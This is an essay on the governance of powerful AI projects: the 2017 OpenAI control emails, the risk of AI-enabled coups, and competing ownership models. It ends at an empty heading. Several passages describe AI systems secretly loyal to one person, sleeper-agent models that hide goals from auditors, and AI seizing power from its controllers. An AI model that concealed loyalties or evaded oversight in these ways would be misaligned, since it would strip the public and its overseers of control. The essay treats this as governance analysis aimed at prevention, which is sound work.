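# Institutional design for a powerful AI project: incentives, checks and balances, and control over who holds power

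## What the rules of a powerful AI project have to prevent

An AI project is an organisation that builds and controls the most capable AI systems of its day. Designing its institutions means deciding who in the project can make which decisions, who appoints them, and who can stop or remove them. Central banks, armies and ordinary firms face the same questions. The answers matter more for an AI project because one whose AI could outperform people at most kinds of work might hold more power than any government or company ever has, and the people running it would decide how to use that power.

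A powerful AI project can be run by a company, a government or an international body. The leading projects today are companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A state programme would put the work under a government, as the Manhattan Project did with the first atomic bombs. An international body would answer to several states under a treaty, but so far this has only been proposed. A project may also change from one form to another. OpenAI (2024) published a July 2017 email in which co-founder Greg Brockman foresaw it remaining a non-profit until the end of that year, becoming a for-profit company from 2018, and later becoming a government project, with question marks in place of a date.

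Every project has a charter, the binding rules that set out its purpose, its bodies, their powers and how people get their posts. A company's charter is its articles and any trust agreements, a state programme's is a statute, and an international body's is a treaty. The charter assigns decision rights, each of which is the authority to make or block a given kind of decision. An early example is in a November 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk describing the non-profit that became OpenAI. Its bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released a technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. The board would consist of Altman, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, who would then elect two outsiders by majority vote.

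If a simple majority counts as the board's consent in a plan like this, three of the five members could release the dangerous technology. Two of the original three could choose both outsiders by voting together. A decision's smallest deciding group is the fewest people who can make it without breaking the rules, and the size of that group is often more informative than a list of the project's committees.

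The classic way to make the number larger is separation of powers, which means giving different decision rights to bodies that do not depend on one another. This independence is hard to achieve. For example, a safety board is not independent if the chief executive can dismiss its members. A project can also be set up as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a US company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. However, the PBC form does not settle who appoints those directors.

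These devices address what economists call the principal-agent problem. It is hard to get someone who acts for others (the agent) to serve their interests when they (the principals) cannot see everything he does. Shareholders have this problem with managers, and voters have it with ministers. In an AI project it occurs at several levels, since the board acts for the public or the owners, the chief executive acts for the board, and the staff act for the chief executive. Managers tend to see an employee's independent will as a drawback, but it can protect the public, because the employee may refuse to cooperate when the chief executive abuses his position.

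### The emails of September 2017

People inside the field have argued about these questions for most of a decade. In the summer of 2017, OpenAI was a non-profit with about 55 staff. Its founders hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across most kinds of work. Sutskever thought the hardware might cost up to $10 billion. The founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise that much money, then spent six weeks negotiating who would control it.

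Musk, who was funding the non-profit, wanted a majority of the shares, the chief executive's job and initial control of the board, according to OpenAI. He outlined the board in an email of 13 September. Investors in a round in which he would hold most of the shares would appoint four directors, and the common shareholders would elect three, in practice Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. The board would grow to twelve, possibly sixteen. Musk wrote that his initial control would "change quickly", and with sixteen directors his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes. But adding or removing any director would require the agreement of all but one of the existing directors.

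That last clause matters more than the stated intention. On a board of seven, an eighth director would need six votes, so any two directors could block the appointment. Musk's four appointees, voting together, could have rejected every new director and kept their four-to-three majority until he agreed to give up control. The email was a late-night sketch whose author said he was very tired, and a lawyer might have fixed the clause. Two days later Musk's wealth manager registered the new company as a PBC, which suggests that the form does little by itself to prevent one person from holding control.

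On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake. The proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them that he did not want such control, but they feared that, whatever he intended at the time, he would choose to keep it once the company made real progress. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", so it was a bad idea to build a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to", especially when others were available.

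Musk had told his co-founders that their ability to leave was their greatest power. In the email, they replied that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual in it, and a threat to resign would lose its force. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control, which is a clear case of the principal-agent problem, reported by the agents themselves. They wrote that they had not been able to fully trust Altman's judgement either, a passage that Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* highlights, and they asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

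According to the time stamps, Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. He left in February 2018.

OpenAI published these emails on its website while Musk was suing it, and it chose and framed them with the lawsuit in mind. The September thread also appears elsewhere. *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it on Internal Tech Emails, a site that publishes correspondence from court filings, and Futurism's *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good* identifies it as an exhibit in the case. The founders' real intentions are disputed. Musk's court filing quotes Brockman's private diary for November 2017 as evidence that Musk's co-founders secretly had other plans, and *The truth Elon left out* is OpenAI's rebuttal. The argument in the email doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity, because a structure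 that is safe only while one man keeps his present intentions is a bad structure even if he is honest about them.

### Five failures, and why the cures conflict

Sutskever and Brockman were worried that a project's own leader could seize control of it. The leader may not plan this from the start. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), an analysis from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that the person most likely to seize power is someone who at first wants much less than total power. That person may even believe that catastrophe will follow unless they take charge.

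Outsiders can also capture a project. A funder who can withhold next year's money can block decisions even if the charter gives them no right to, and Musk tried to do this in his reply of 20 September. A few months later he proposed making OpenAI part of Tesla, whose directors owe their duty to Tesla's shareholders. Governments have stronger means. A head of state can demand access to a company's systems on national security grounds, and the company may find it very hard to refuse.

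Drift from the purpose is slower and can happen without anyone intending it. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that OpenAI must try its best to remain a non-profit and that its fiduciary duty should be to humanity. Fourteen months later OpenAI announced a capped-profit company, governed by the non-profit, because it saw no other way to raise the capital. Whether that was drift or sensible adaptation is disputed, and OpenAI's founders ended up in court over what they had meant it to be. When a purpose is stated in only one sentence, it is hard to judge how far a project has departed from it.

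Rivalry leads to reckless haste. Brockman's email of January 2018 also promised that OpenAI would not "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". Earlier the same day, Musk had told him that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google and needed "immediate and dramatic action". Both men were responding to competition from Google, and a project might sincerely hold Brockman's view and still act on Musk's.

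The rules also have to prevent paralysis, where so many people hold vetoes that the project cannot act. Paralysis is riskier than it may look, because a deadlocked board cannot withdraw a dangerous system, dismiss a bad chief executive or fix a rule that has stopped working, and meanwhile a less careful rival may overtake the project. Musk's voting rule would also have produced paralysis. On a board of sixteen, removing a director would have taken fifteen votes, so two dissenters could have kept a colleague in office whatever he had done.

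A designer cannot maximize every protection, because the protections conflict with one another. Vetoes that restrain a leader also make paralysis more likely. A state strong enough to restrain a chief executive is also strong enough to take the project from him. If the founders make the project's purpose unchangeable to keep it from drifting, their successors will be unable to correct a mistake in it. Refusing money from powerful funders keeps them off the board but can leave the project underfunded, and in 2017 the founders of OpenAI believed that a project without billions of dollars would soon become irrelevant.

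Security also conflicts with oversight. Restricting a dangerous capability to a few people makes theft and misuse less likely, but leaves fewer people able to check on those who have it. Davidson and colleagues strongly advise against letting any single actor hold such a capability alone. They add that barring everyone doesn't easily solve this, because if the ban has a loophole, the one person who finds it will be the only one with access.

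The hardest of these conflicts is over merging all frontier development into a single project. A merger would ease the race, free up money for safety work and make it harder for foreign states to steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. It would also remove every independent developer capable of checking the project's systems, reduce the commercial incentive to share those systems, and leave the government and the army dependent on one supplier. Davidson and colleagues oppose merging unless other risks make it necessary. They do not quantify the benefits or the harms, so their conclusion is a judgement, and someone more worried about the race could reasonably disagree.

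### Rulers who no longer need anyone

A nuclear programme could suffer all five of those failures. Davidson and colleagues describe a danger specific to AI, the AI-enabled coup, in which one person or a small group seizes power using AI systems in place of the human supporters that earlier plotters needed.

Even dictators need soldiers to apply force, officials to carry out orders, and a large workforce to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse, delay or talk to a journalist. Such resistance has been an important check on power throughout history, and it is a large part of why mature democracies hardly ever suffer military coups. Their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

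In an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why the expectation matters. Hardly anyone in an army wants to fight his own side, so each unit tries to back whoever is going to win, which depends on what the other units do. Obedience to either the government or the usurper can therefore sustain itself, because everyone obeys whichever one everyone else seems to obey. A minority that shifts expectations can win against a majority that dislikes it. Keeping power is harder, because the country still has to function. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed power back after too much of society had turned against the way it governed.

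Sufficiently capable AI would loosen both constraints, since machines could replace the soldiers and the uncooperative society. Davidson and colleagues mean AI far beyond what existed in April 2025, systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and persuasion. They also expect there to be very many such systems. On one forecast they use, the largest AI company of 2030 will have about 10^23 computing operations a second, while estimates for a human brain run from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run between 10^23 ÷ 10^17, or one million, and 10^23 ÷ 10^13, or ten billion, human-equivalent workers. They favour the upper end. The range is extremely wide and the efficiency assumption is a big one, but the argument would hold even at the bottom of the range, because a leader with a million capable workers who never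 refuse can do without the consent of a great many people.

Governments might also become less accountable to their citizens if revenue from AI projects makes them less dependent on taxes. This often happens with governments that rely on oil revenue.

AI would solve the leader's principal-agent problem of getting subordinates to do what he wants, but it would make the leader much harder for the public to control. Davidson and colleagues break this down into three risk factors.

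The most straightforward risk is that AI systems openly obey one person, which is called singular loyalty. This requires no conspiracy, because leaders have legitimate authority and a system that follows its superior's instructions appears to be working properly. Today's military AI also follows instructions, but human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. Removing the operators removes their legal judgement too, unless someone deliberately restores it. A president can argue, with some plausibility, that military machines should obey the commander-in-chief. Davidson told AXRP that he was not confident a line-by-line reading of the US Constitution would forbid this, although he thinks its intention clearly does. The equivalent in a company is a chief executive who replaces his staff with systems that answer to him. War or emergency makes all of this more likely by increasing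 the pressure to deploy and reducing scrutiny.

If people would resist an AI system that was openly loyal to a leader, the leader might hide that loyalty. A system has a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately trained or designed it to serve a particular person or group while it appears to serve its institution. Davidson and colleagues compare such a system to a spy. The comparison is fair but understates the danger, because a whole AI workforce can descend from one compromised model, while a recruited spy is only one official. They think senior figures inside AI projects are the most likely to create secret loyalties, ahead of government officials and foreign adversaries. As AI systems take over designing their successors, a loyalty in one generation could pass into later ones and so reach institutions far from the original project.

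Researchers have built demonstration models, known as sleeper agents, that hide a goal until they can act on it. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that in April 2025 such deception was basic and easy to discover, and that nobody could easily have slipped a secret loyalty into a prominent system without coworkers noticing. Methods of detection and concealment will both improve. They worry that auditors could be badly outmatched if they have weaker AI than the project or little access to its models and data. They therefore recommend independent audits with deep access.

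Both kinds of loyalty are most dangerous after governments and armies have adopted AI widely. Exclusive access to the best systems would be dangerous even without wide adoption. People could use superhuman advice on political strategy to hold one another in check if everyone had it, but not if only one office did. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading projects to fall. They cite a forecast that a single training run at the frontier will cost more than $1 billion by early 2027, which few organisations can afford. A project whose AI does its own research could also get far ahead of all the others. A commission of the US Congress has already called for a Manhattan Project for AI.

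They expect access to narrow inside each project too. Rules will, for good reason, keep the most dangerous capabilities from the public and from many employees. But a chief executive can ask for an exemption on grounds of productivity, or a head of state on grounds of national security, and it is hard to imagine an employee refusing. Many researchers now need the best models for their work, but they will lose that reason for access once AI replaces them. Outsiders might not even know what the project's models could do. In April 2025, no law required companies to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally.

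Each of these conditions makes the others easier to bring about. AI systems that openly obey a leader can help him build secret loyalty into their successors, and exclusive access to the best AI makes it less likely that anyone else will detect it. Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional state programme, Project Prometheus, in which the US government puts all frontier development under one director with very broad authority. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that defence officials will misuse the technology, and on the advice of a system that only he may consult, he makes all later systems secretly loyal to him. He eventually becomes head of state. The scenario is a useful exercise for someone drafting a charter, though not evidence of how likely such an outcome is, because the director believes throughout that he is preventing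 a misuse of power and never needs anyone else's approval.

### Would anyone stop them?

Unlike most countries, companies have no army. Arms manufacturers have built fighter aircraft for generations without turning them on their own governments. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised this with Davidson, who knew of no counterexample. Davidson suggested that this is because weapons need soldiers, who are strongly committed to the rule of law, and because no single manufacturer supplies everything. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and one dominant AI project might end up designing the systems that all the manufacturers sell.

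Davidson then raised several difficulties for his own scenario. A company would have to hide its intentions from its staff and customers. It would also have to evade tests that nobody had invented yet, which might expose an old model years later. The armed forces would review what they bought. They would also use hundreds of different systems that interact in complicated ways, and it might be too hard for one company to control them all. A head of state avoids most of these difficulties because he can act openly and claim the right to do so. Company leaders have the advantage in access, which they get by default. Davidson did not settle which route was more likely.

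This weakens the argument that the state would stop them. The state may well stop a company that plots in secret against a government with comparable AI. But the argument fails when the head of that government is the one seizing power, and Davidson and colleagues think the state could fail to stop even a company, if the company had built up enough industrial strength before the government tried to break it up.

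When Filan asked for a probability, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent and called the figure "very made up". He reasoned that two uncertain steps, each perhaps 40 per cent likely, would both have to happen, which comes to 16 per cent. He added that he should perhaps estimate the company and government routes separately and add them up, which would raise the figure further. The case for careful charters doesn't depend on this number, which is too rough to quote as a forecast.

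Rival projects could, to a fair extent, act as a check on one another. Davidson and colleagues accept that the danger is significantly greater with only one project at the frontier. In the interview, Davidson said that even two companies would bring much of the benefit, since each could examine the other's systems for hidden loyalties, and an army could give one company's AI the power to shut down the other's. Filan observed that employees change jobs and carry news with them, so no company gets very far ahead or keeps a very large secret. That check seems real at present, but it depends on the companies still employing people.

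Rivalry between AI projects stops working as a check on power once one project has a long lead. It also does little to stop a president who installs obedient AI systems in the army by means that look lawful. Other people's AI can analyse what he is doing and recommend a response, but it has no formal authority and no access to government equipment. A handful of competing companies might also be in a weak position to refuse if the president demanded AI without safeguards. Davidson prefers several carefully regulated projects. But he considered the arrangements of 2025 so poor that he thinks a single project could still improve on them, provided that its designers had the danger of a coup in mind from the start.

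Someone who wants to seize power with AI needs systems that obey him, and alignment, the work of getting AI to pursue the goals that people intend, is an unsolved problem. Davidson and colleagues argue that this would deter him only if alignment visibly failed. If alignment succeeds, he can align the systems to himself as readily as to the public good. If it fails and nobody notices, he will make his attempt anyway and may hold power for a while, until the AI systems take it from him.

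Filan suggested, more hopefully, that a company that has taught an AI to hide its true loyalty ought to wonder whether the AI is also hiding something from the company. Even a leader who was 95 per cent sure of the system would be accepting a one-in-twenty chance of handing everything to a machine, and Filan asked why people who already live comfortably would do that. Davidson replied that being able to deceive is different from being inclined to, and that a company prepared to release the system anyway has already accepted most of the risk. Filan pointed out that a plotter would have to spread his systems further and faster than he otherwise would, and Davidson granted that this provides some hope. The risk of losing control to the AI seems to be a real but limited deterrent, because it depends on the leader's own estimate of the danger, and people bold enough to attempt to seize power this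 way are probably not the ones with the gravest doubts about their technology.

Developers could also train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, and so restore some of the check on power that reluctant soldiers used to provide. But in a constitutional dispute someone has to say what the law requires, and if every system deferred to a committee on that question, the committee could seize power itself.

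Under any charter, a leader bent on power might remove the safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this risk but reply that some safeguards bind two parties, such as the terms of a contract between a company and a government, so neither can drop them alone. Taking powers away from a board also antagonises the people who hold them. And they argue that many of those who might seize power are opportunists, who would use an opening but wouldn't work to create one. This last claim is a plausible assumption about character, and much of their reply depends on it.

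They also argue that everyone, including powerful leaders, has reason to want protection against a seizure of power as long as nobody knows who will be in a position to attempt one. That reason weakens for whoever pulls ahead, and staff become less able to insist on safeguards as AI takes over their work. Sutskever and Brockman could refuse Musk's terms in September 2017 because nobody could then build AGI without researchers like them.

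## Choosing who owns the project and which state stands behind it

A project's staff will lose much of their power to refuse as AI takes over their work, so someone outside the project has to be able to stop its leaders. Who can do that depends largely on who owns the project and which state's law it operates under. The main candidates for owner are a regulated private company, a single government, a coalition of states, and a company that sells its shares to investors and governments worldwide, an arrangement the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls open global investment.

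| Owner | Who could most easily abuse it | Who could stop them | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated private company | The chief executive or the largest shareholders | The government, the courts, rival companies | Exists already |
| One government | The head of state or the project's director | The legislature and courts, if they know enough; foreign states, by threats | Possible under existing US law on one reading |
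| Coalition of states | The member with the most votes | The other members | Needs a treaty and American consent |
| Open global investment | Whoever holds the shares with extra votes | The host government, other shareholders | Close to present practice, but investors need new guarantees |

### What a government can already do to a company

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first project to build AGI got so far ahead that it became, in effect, a world government. It argues that a private company is the least likely owner to reach that position, because its government starts with far more force and can monitor or seize the company. No one within the country has that kind of power over a government's own project, and foreign states could only take steps such as threatening war or cutting off chipmaking equipment.

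Even so, Forethought concludes that in this scenario a government should lead the project. Corporate governance was not designed to control political power, and a chief executive with AGI could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Forethought also expects the state to take over a successful private project anyway, hastily and without involving other countries. Private ownership has a problem either way, because a takeover would produce a badly prepared state project, and without one the company would lack the check that made it look safe.

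Governments also have plenty of power over companies without seizing them. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) lists the ways the US government controls arms manufacturers, although it typically owns no shares in them. The government is their main customer, issues security clearances, limits what they may share with foreigners, stations employees in their plants and can block foreign investors. Under the Defense Production Act, it can also make a firm disclose its capabilities and put government orders first.

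In 2026 the US government used procurement law against Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for "all lawful uses", but the company objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. After talks failed, the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March under two statutes. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the designation let the government forbid its contractors to use Anthropic's products.

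Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that one was invalid under its statute and unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. She granted a permanent injunction, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports no further action in that case.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, does not require malice. It said the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", because Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude and Claude had refused some government users' requests. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate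 the government version of Claude after deployment, but the majority thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had meant the act for threats such as foreign sabotage, and that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse judged a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The designation remains in force unless the courts or the government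 change it.

This made refusal damaging for Anthropic, though it did not give the government shares in the company, a seat on its board or its model weights. Anthropic's customers bear part of the burden, since contractors may have to trace, report and end their use of Claude in government work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, whose commentary is openly critical of the ruling, says the government itself kept using Claude after the designation.

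Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons would be very useful to a head of state who wanted to stay in power illegally, and training an AI to refuse such work is one of the few ways a company can hold him back. The majority's reasoning matters to anyone drafting a charter because, under this ruling, the ability to enforce such a refusal through training can make the company a security risk.

The government seems to accept some limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If that is accurate, the dispute with Anthropic may have been as much about who enforces the limits as about the limits themselves. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, welcomed the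 September ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

Michael also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October, days after AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on policing themselves. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, its other leaders include the Federal Trade Commission chairman, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds the vice-president and the treasury secretary.

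The Force is a coordinating committee. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* points out that it will not operate as a research laboratory. It has 120 days, or until about 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement, to report on the risks of AI and the proper role of the federal government. It is instructed to recommend stronger federal responses under existing authorities, so it brings no new legal power over companies. But it puts officials responsible for intelligence, military technology and competition policy on one committee under the president, and the named members include no one from Congress. That would make a state takeover easier to organise, though nothing in its reported tasks points to one.

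### One government, with safeguards

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if the US government did take over, without taking a position on whether it should. Read literally, the Defense Production Act might let the president compel companies to accept contracts, and let him direct so many chips to the project that nobody else could train a frontier model. It is uncertain whether he could do this in practice without Congress or the courts.

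The Manhattan Project, the best-known precedent, shows how little oversight a state project can have. Bostrom recalls that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about it, and that Vice-President Harry Truman did not know until after Roosevelt died.

The most important of Hastings-Woodhouse's seven safeguards is a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority from Congress. She suggests appointing it the same way as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints up to five members to that board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. It can only make recommendations to the Department of Energy, whereas her board could forbid the project to train or use a model.

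The technical teams would have to give the board a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. They would need one before and after the main stage of training, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model gained access to more systems or data. A supermajority would have to approve each step. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a full safety case for systems much more advanced than today's, so she thinks the project would probably have to pause.

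Under her pause rules, a junior researcher could halt a training run through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and if nobody lower down resolved the concern, the board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order a halt.

A third safeguard would get bad news to the top quickly. Teams would report at regular intervals, after every set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a capability on a prepared list. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a system modelled on CRITIC, an American intelligence alert system. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Employees who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue their case anonymously.

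She would also have specialist auditors examine the project's safety work, perhaps under a special inspector general. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people who decide whether to proceed do not also estimate the danger. Her remaining safeguards are a division to prepare for crises with rival states, a laboratory to develop ways of verifying treaties, and board-approved limits on how much of the project's research AI may do.

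Most of this protects against AI that escapes control or helps someone build a weapon. Hastings-Woodhouse puts the concentration of power outside her scope, though she asks for a response plan for internal power grabs. She confines the board as far as possible to technical safety and leaves the strategic use of AI to the rest of the government. This keeps the board from becoming a ruling committee, but an AI system that reliably obeyed only the president could pass every checkpoint. To guard against a coup, the board would also have to examine whom each system obeys, and the president could not have the power to replace board members at will.

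### A coalition modelled on Intelsat

The philosopher William MacAskill would rather have several governments restrain one another. He set out a detailed design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026). He based it on Intelsat, an intergovernmental body in Washington that built a global satellite network. Its member states were shareholders and voted roughly in proportion to their investment in the system and their use of it.

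The new body would have nine founding members. Five are the English-speaking countries that already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would also be founders because the semiconductor industry depends on them. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Both could become ordinary members. He concedes that the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

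The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries in good standing, half of it split equally and half by population. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages.

Votes are proportional to equity, except that companies get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the votes on those shares lapsed, the United States would hold about 67.5 per cent of the remaining votes (52 ÷ 77), just above the two-thirds that MacAskill requires for major decisions. He would also require the consent of most founders for such decisions, distribute the model weights among the founders and give each a shutdown switch. These protections would matter a great deal if American voting power grew in this way.

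The body would contract one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so it would not need its own laboratories. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies could otherwise manage, and it would own the resulting models. Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10^27 computing operations outside the project without the body's approval, and the body could change that threshold over time.

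Countries outside the project would also have a reason to cooperate. If they stayed below the threshold and did not attack members, they would receive a share of the profits, cheap access to some of the models, trade in AI products and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade. The aim is to make waiting for a share more attractive than stealing the weights, sabotaging the project or racing against it.

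MacAskill expects a coalition to insist on checks and balances for two reasons. First, each country will fear that the others might disempower it. Second, leaders of democracies rarely want authoritarian rule, so the median leader is much less likely to want it than one picked at random.

To illustrate the argument about the median, suppose that one democratic leader in ten would like to rule as an autocrat, and that each leader's ambitions are independent of the others'. The chance of such a leader is then 10 per cent in a single country, but the chance of at least five among nine leaders is about 0.09 per cent. That protection depends on equal votes. Since the United States could decide ordinary matters alone, the risk on those matters returns to 10 per cent. Allied countries also tend to share political moods, so their leaders' ambitions may not be independent. The argument from mutual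 fear holds up better because it concerns the treaty negotiations, when the partners can still refuse to join.

Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a body of all countries partly because of public opinion. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people said that rule by a strong leader or by the military would be a good way to govern. The figure was lower, at 31 per cent, in the countries most likely to take part in a joint project, but that is still a lot of support for autocratic rule.

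The United States would have to agree to all this. MacAskill thinks cost-sharing, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips might persuade it. The partners could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets or build a rival project. He grants that such threats are far outside current politics and would become plausible mainly if leaders believed AI was about to improve itself very quickly, which he thinks is the less likely case.

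He supports the whole idea only tentatively. When he compares it with well-regulated private companies, he worries about an untried form of government, slow and poor decisions by a bureaucracy, and concentrated power. The bureaucracy could cause the project to fall behind its competitors, or manage its AI so incompetently that the AI takes over.

### Shares for anyone who will buy them

Bostrom thinks a treaty organisation would probably take too long to set up. He would keep AI development in companies and let people, charities, pension funds and governments worldwide buy shares in them, including governments hostile to the host country. This relies mostly on existing institutions, since several big technology companies are already publicly traded and property law is much older than any scheme designed for AGI. Politicians and wealthy people who owned shares would have a personal reason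 to oppose a government seizure. A rival state that bought a stake in the leading project might also feel slightly less need to race against it or sabotage it.

Bostrom argues that open ownership would be fairer than a national project, based on the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. If the 4.2 per cent of humanity who live in the United States shared a national project equally and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for world share ownership is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which would make open ownership slightly more equal. He admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence.

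The design allows some shareholders to have more control than their share of the money, which the calculation does not take into account. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote, a second class carries ten, and founder shares for "key parties" carry 1,000. If founder shares were 1 per cent of the total and all the others were ordinary, the founder shareholders would have 1,000 ÷ 1,099, or 91 per cent, of the votes. Bostrom says that the numbers are only illustrative and that voting rights should ideally be widely held. Still, one person could control a project with millions of owners in every country.

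Investors would also need confidence that the host government would not take the company. Bostrom suggests that the government promise, in law or treaty if possible, not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their stakes. The company could keep some data centres abroad, and foreign governments could jointly hold keys to shut down those in the United States. The host government could still ban dangerous products and halt development, so the company and the state could each block the other.

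Those promises would leave a lot out, as Anthropic's dispute shows. The government neither took the company's property nor forced anyone to sell, and restrictions on what the government and its contractors may buy would not have broken any of the promises. Guarantees against seizing a company could also make it harder for the state to act quickly if the company's own leaders attempted a coup.

### One project or several

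MacAskill wants his project to have at least a temporary monopoly. Bostrom takes no side, saying open investment could work with one company or many. Davidson and colleagues prefer several projects because rivals can check one another's systems for hidden loyalties. The main argument for a single project is that it would have time to be careful.

A project with a wide lead can pause when its AI reaches a dangerous level so that its researchers can add safeguards. If competitors are close behind, a long pause may hand the lead to someone less careful. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy, as of 2025, allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single government project could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it without worrying about domestic rivals, though foreign rivals could still be a concern. MacAskill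 would even accept faster progress towards AGI in return for the ability to stop and start.

A company can sometimes pause despite competition. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to strengthen its security and safety work. According to Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*, Amodei estimated that the leading American companies were only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models was usually no more than six to twelve months. Six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months, and a company in that position could hardly stop for a year.

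Rivalry can also make a company's good intentions less effective. Bostrom notes that if one company refuses to sell something harmful, another may sell it. A government that wanted AI without safeguards would find a monopolist harder to replace than one of several suppliers, but it would also have more reason to seize the monopolist.

Merging all the American projects would not end competition with China. The Soviet bloc built its own satellite system, Intersputnik, alongside Intelsat. Bostrom observes that none of these ownership models prevents rival projects unless states separately agree to ban them.

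Governments that start with several projects can merge them later, but it would be hard to restore competition once one project had all the researchers, chips and weights. MacAskill replies that the opportunity to merge may not last, because on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and governments may find it politically difficult to outspend that. Regulators could get some of the benefit of a single project by imposing the same pause thresholds on every domestic company. It seems wiser to try this before a merger, while it remains possible, because it keeps rivals who can check one another. Shared thresholds would not be enough if safety required a pause of years and foreign developers would not join in.

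### What the owner leaves undecided

The choice of owner determines which courts and legislature have authority over the project, who pays for it, who could send police or soldiers to its data centres, and who may write its first charter. It does little to determine how many people would have to agree before the project did something dangerous. One founder could control Bostrom's company through shares with extra votes, and one government could make most decisions in MacAskill's coalition. A private company whose charter required the consent of several independent bodies might be harder to misuse than either.

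Ownership also doesn't determine whom the AI obeys. MacAskill's draft treaty lets the project constrain the rules its AI follows, and its example is a ban on loyalty to any single country or person. A company or a national programme could adopt the same ban. Under any owner, the charter still has to specify who may change it and how many of them must agree.

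## Dividing decisions among separate bodies

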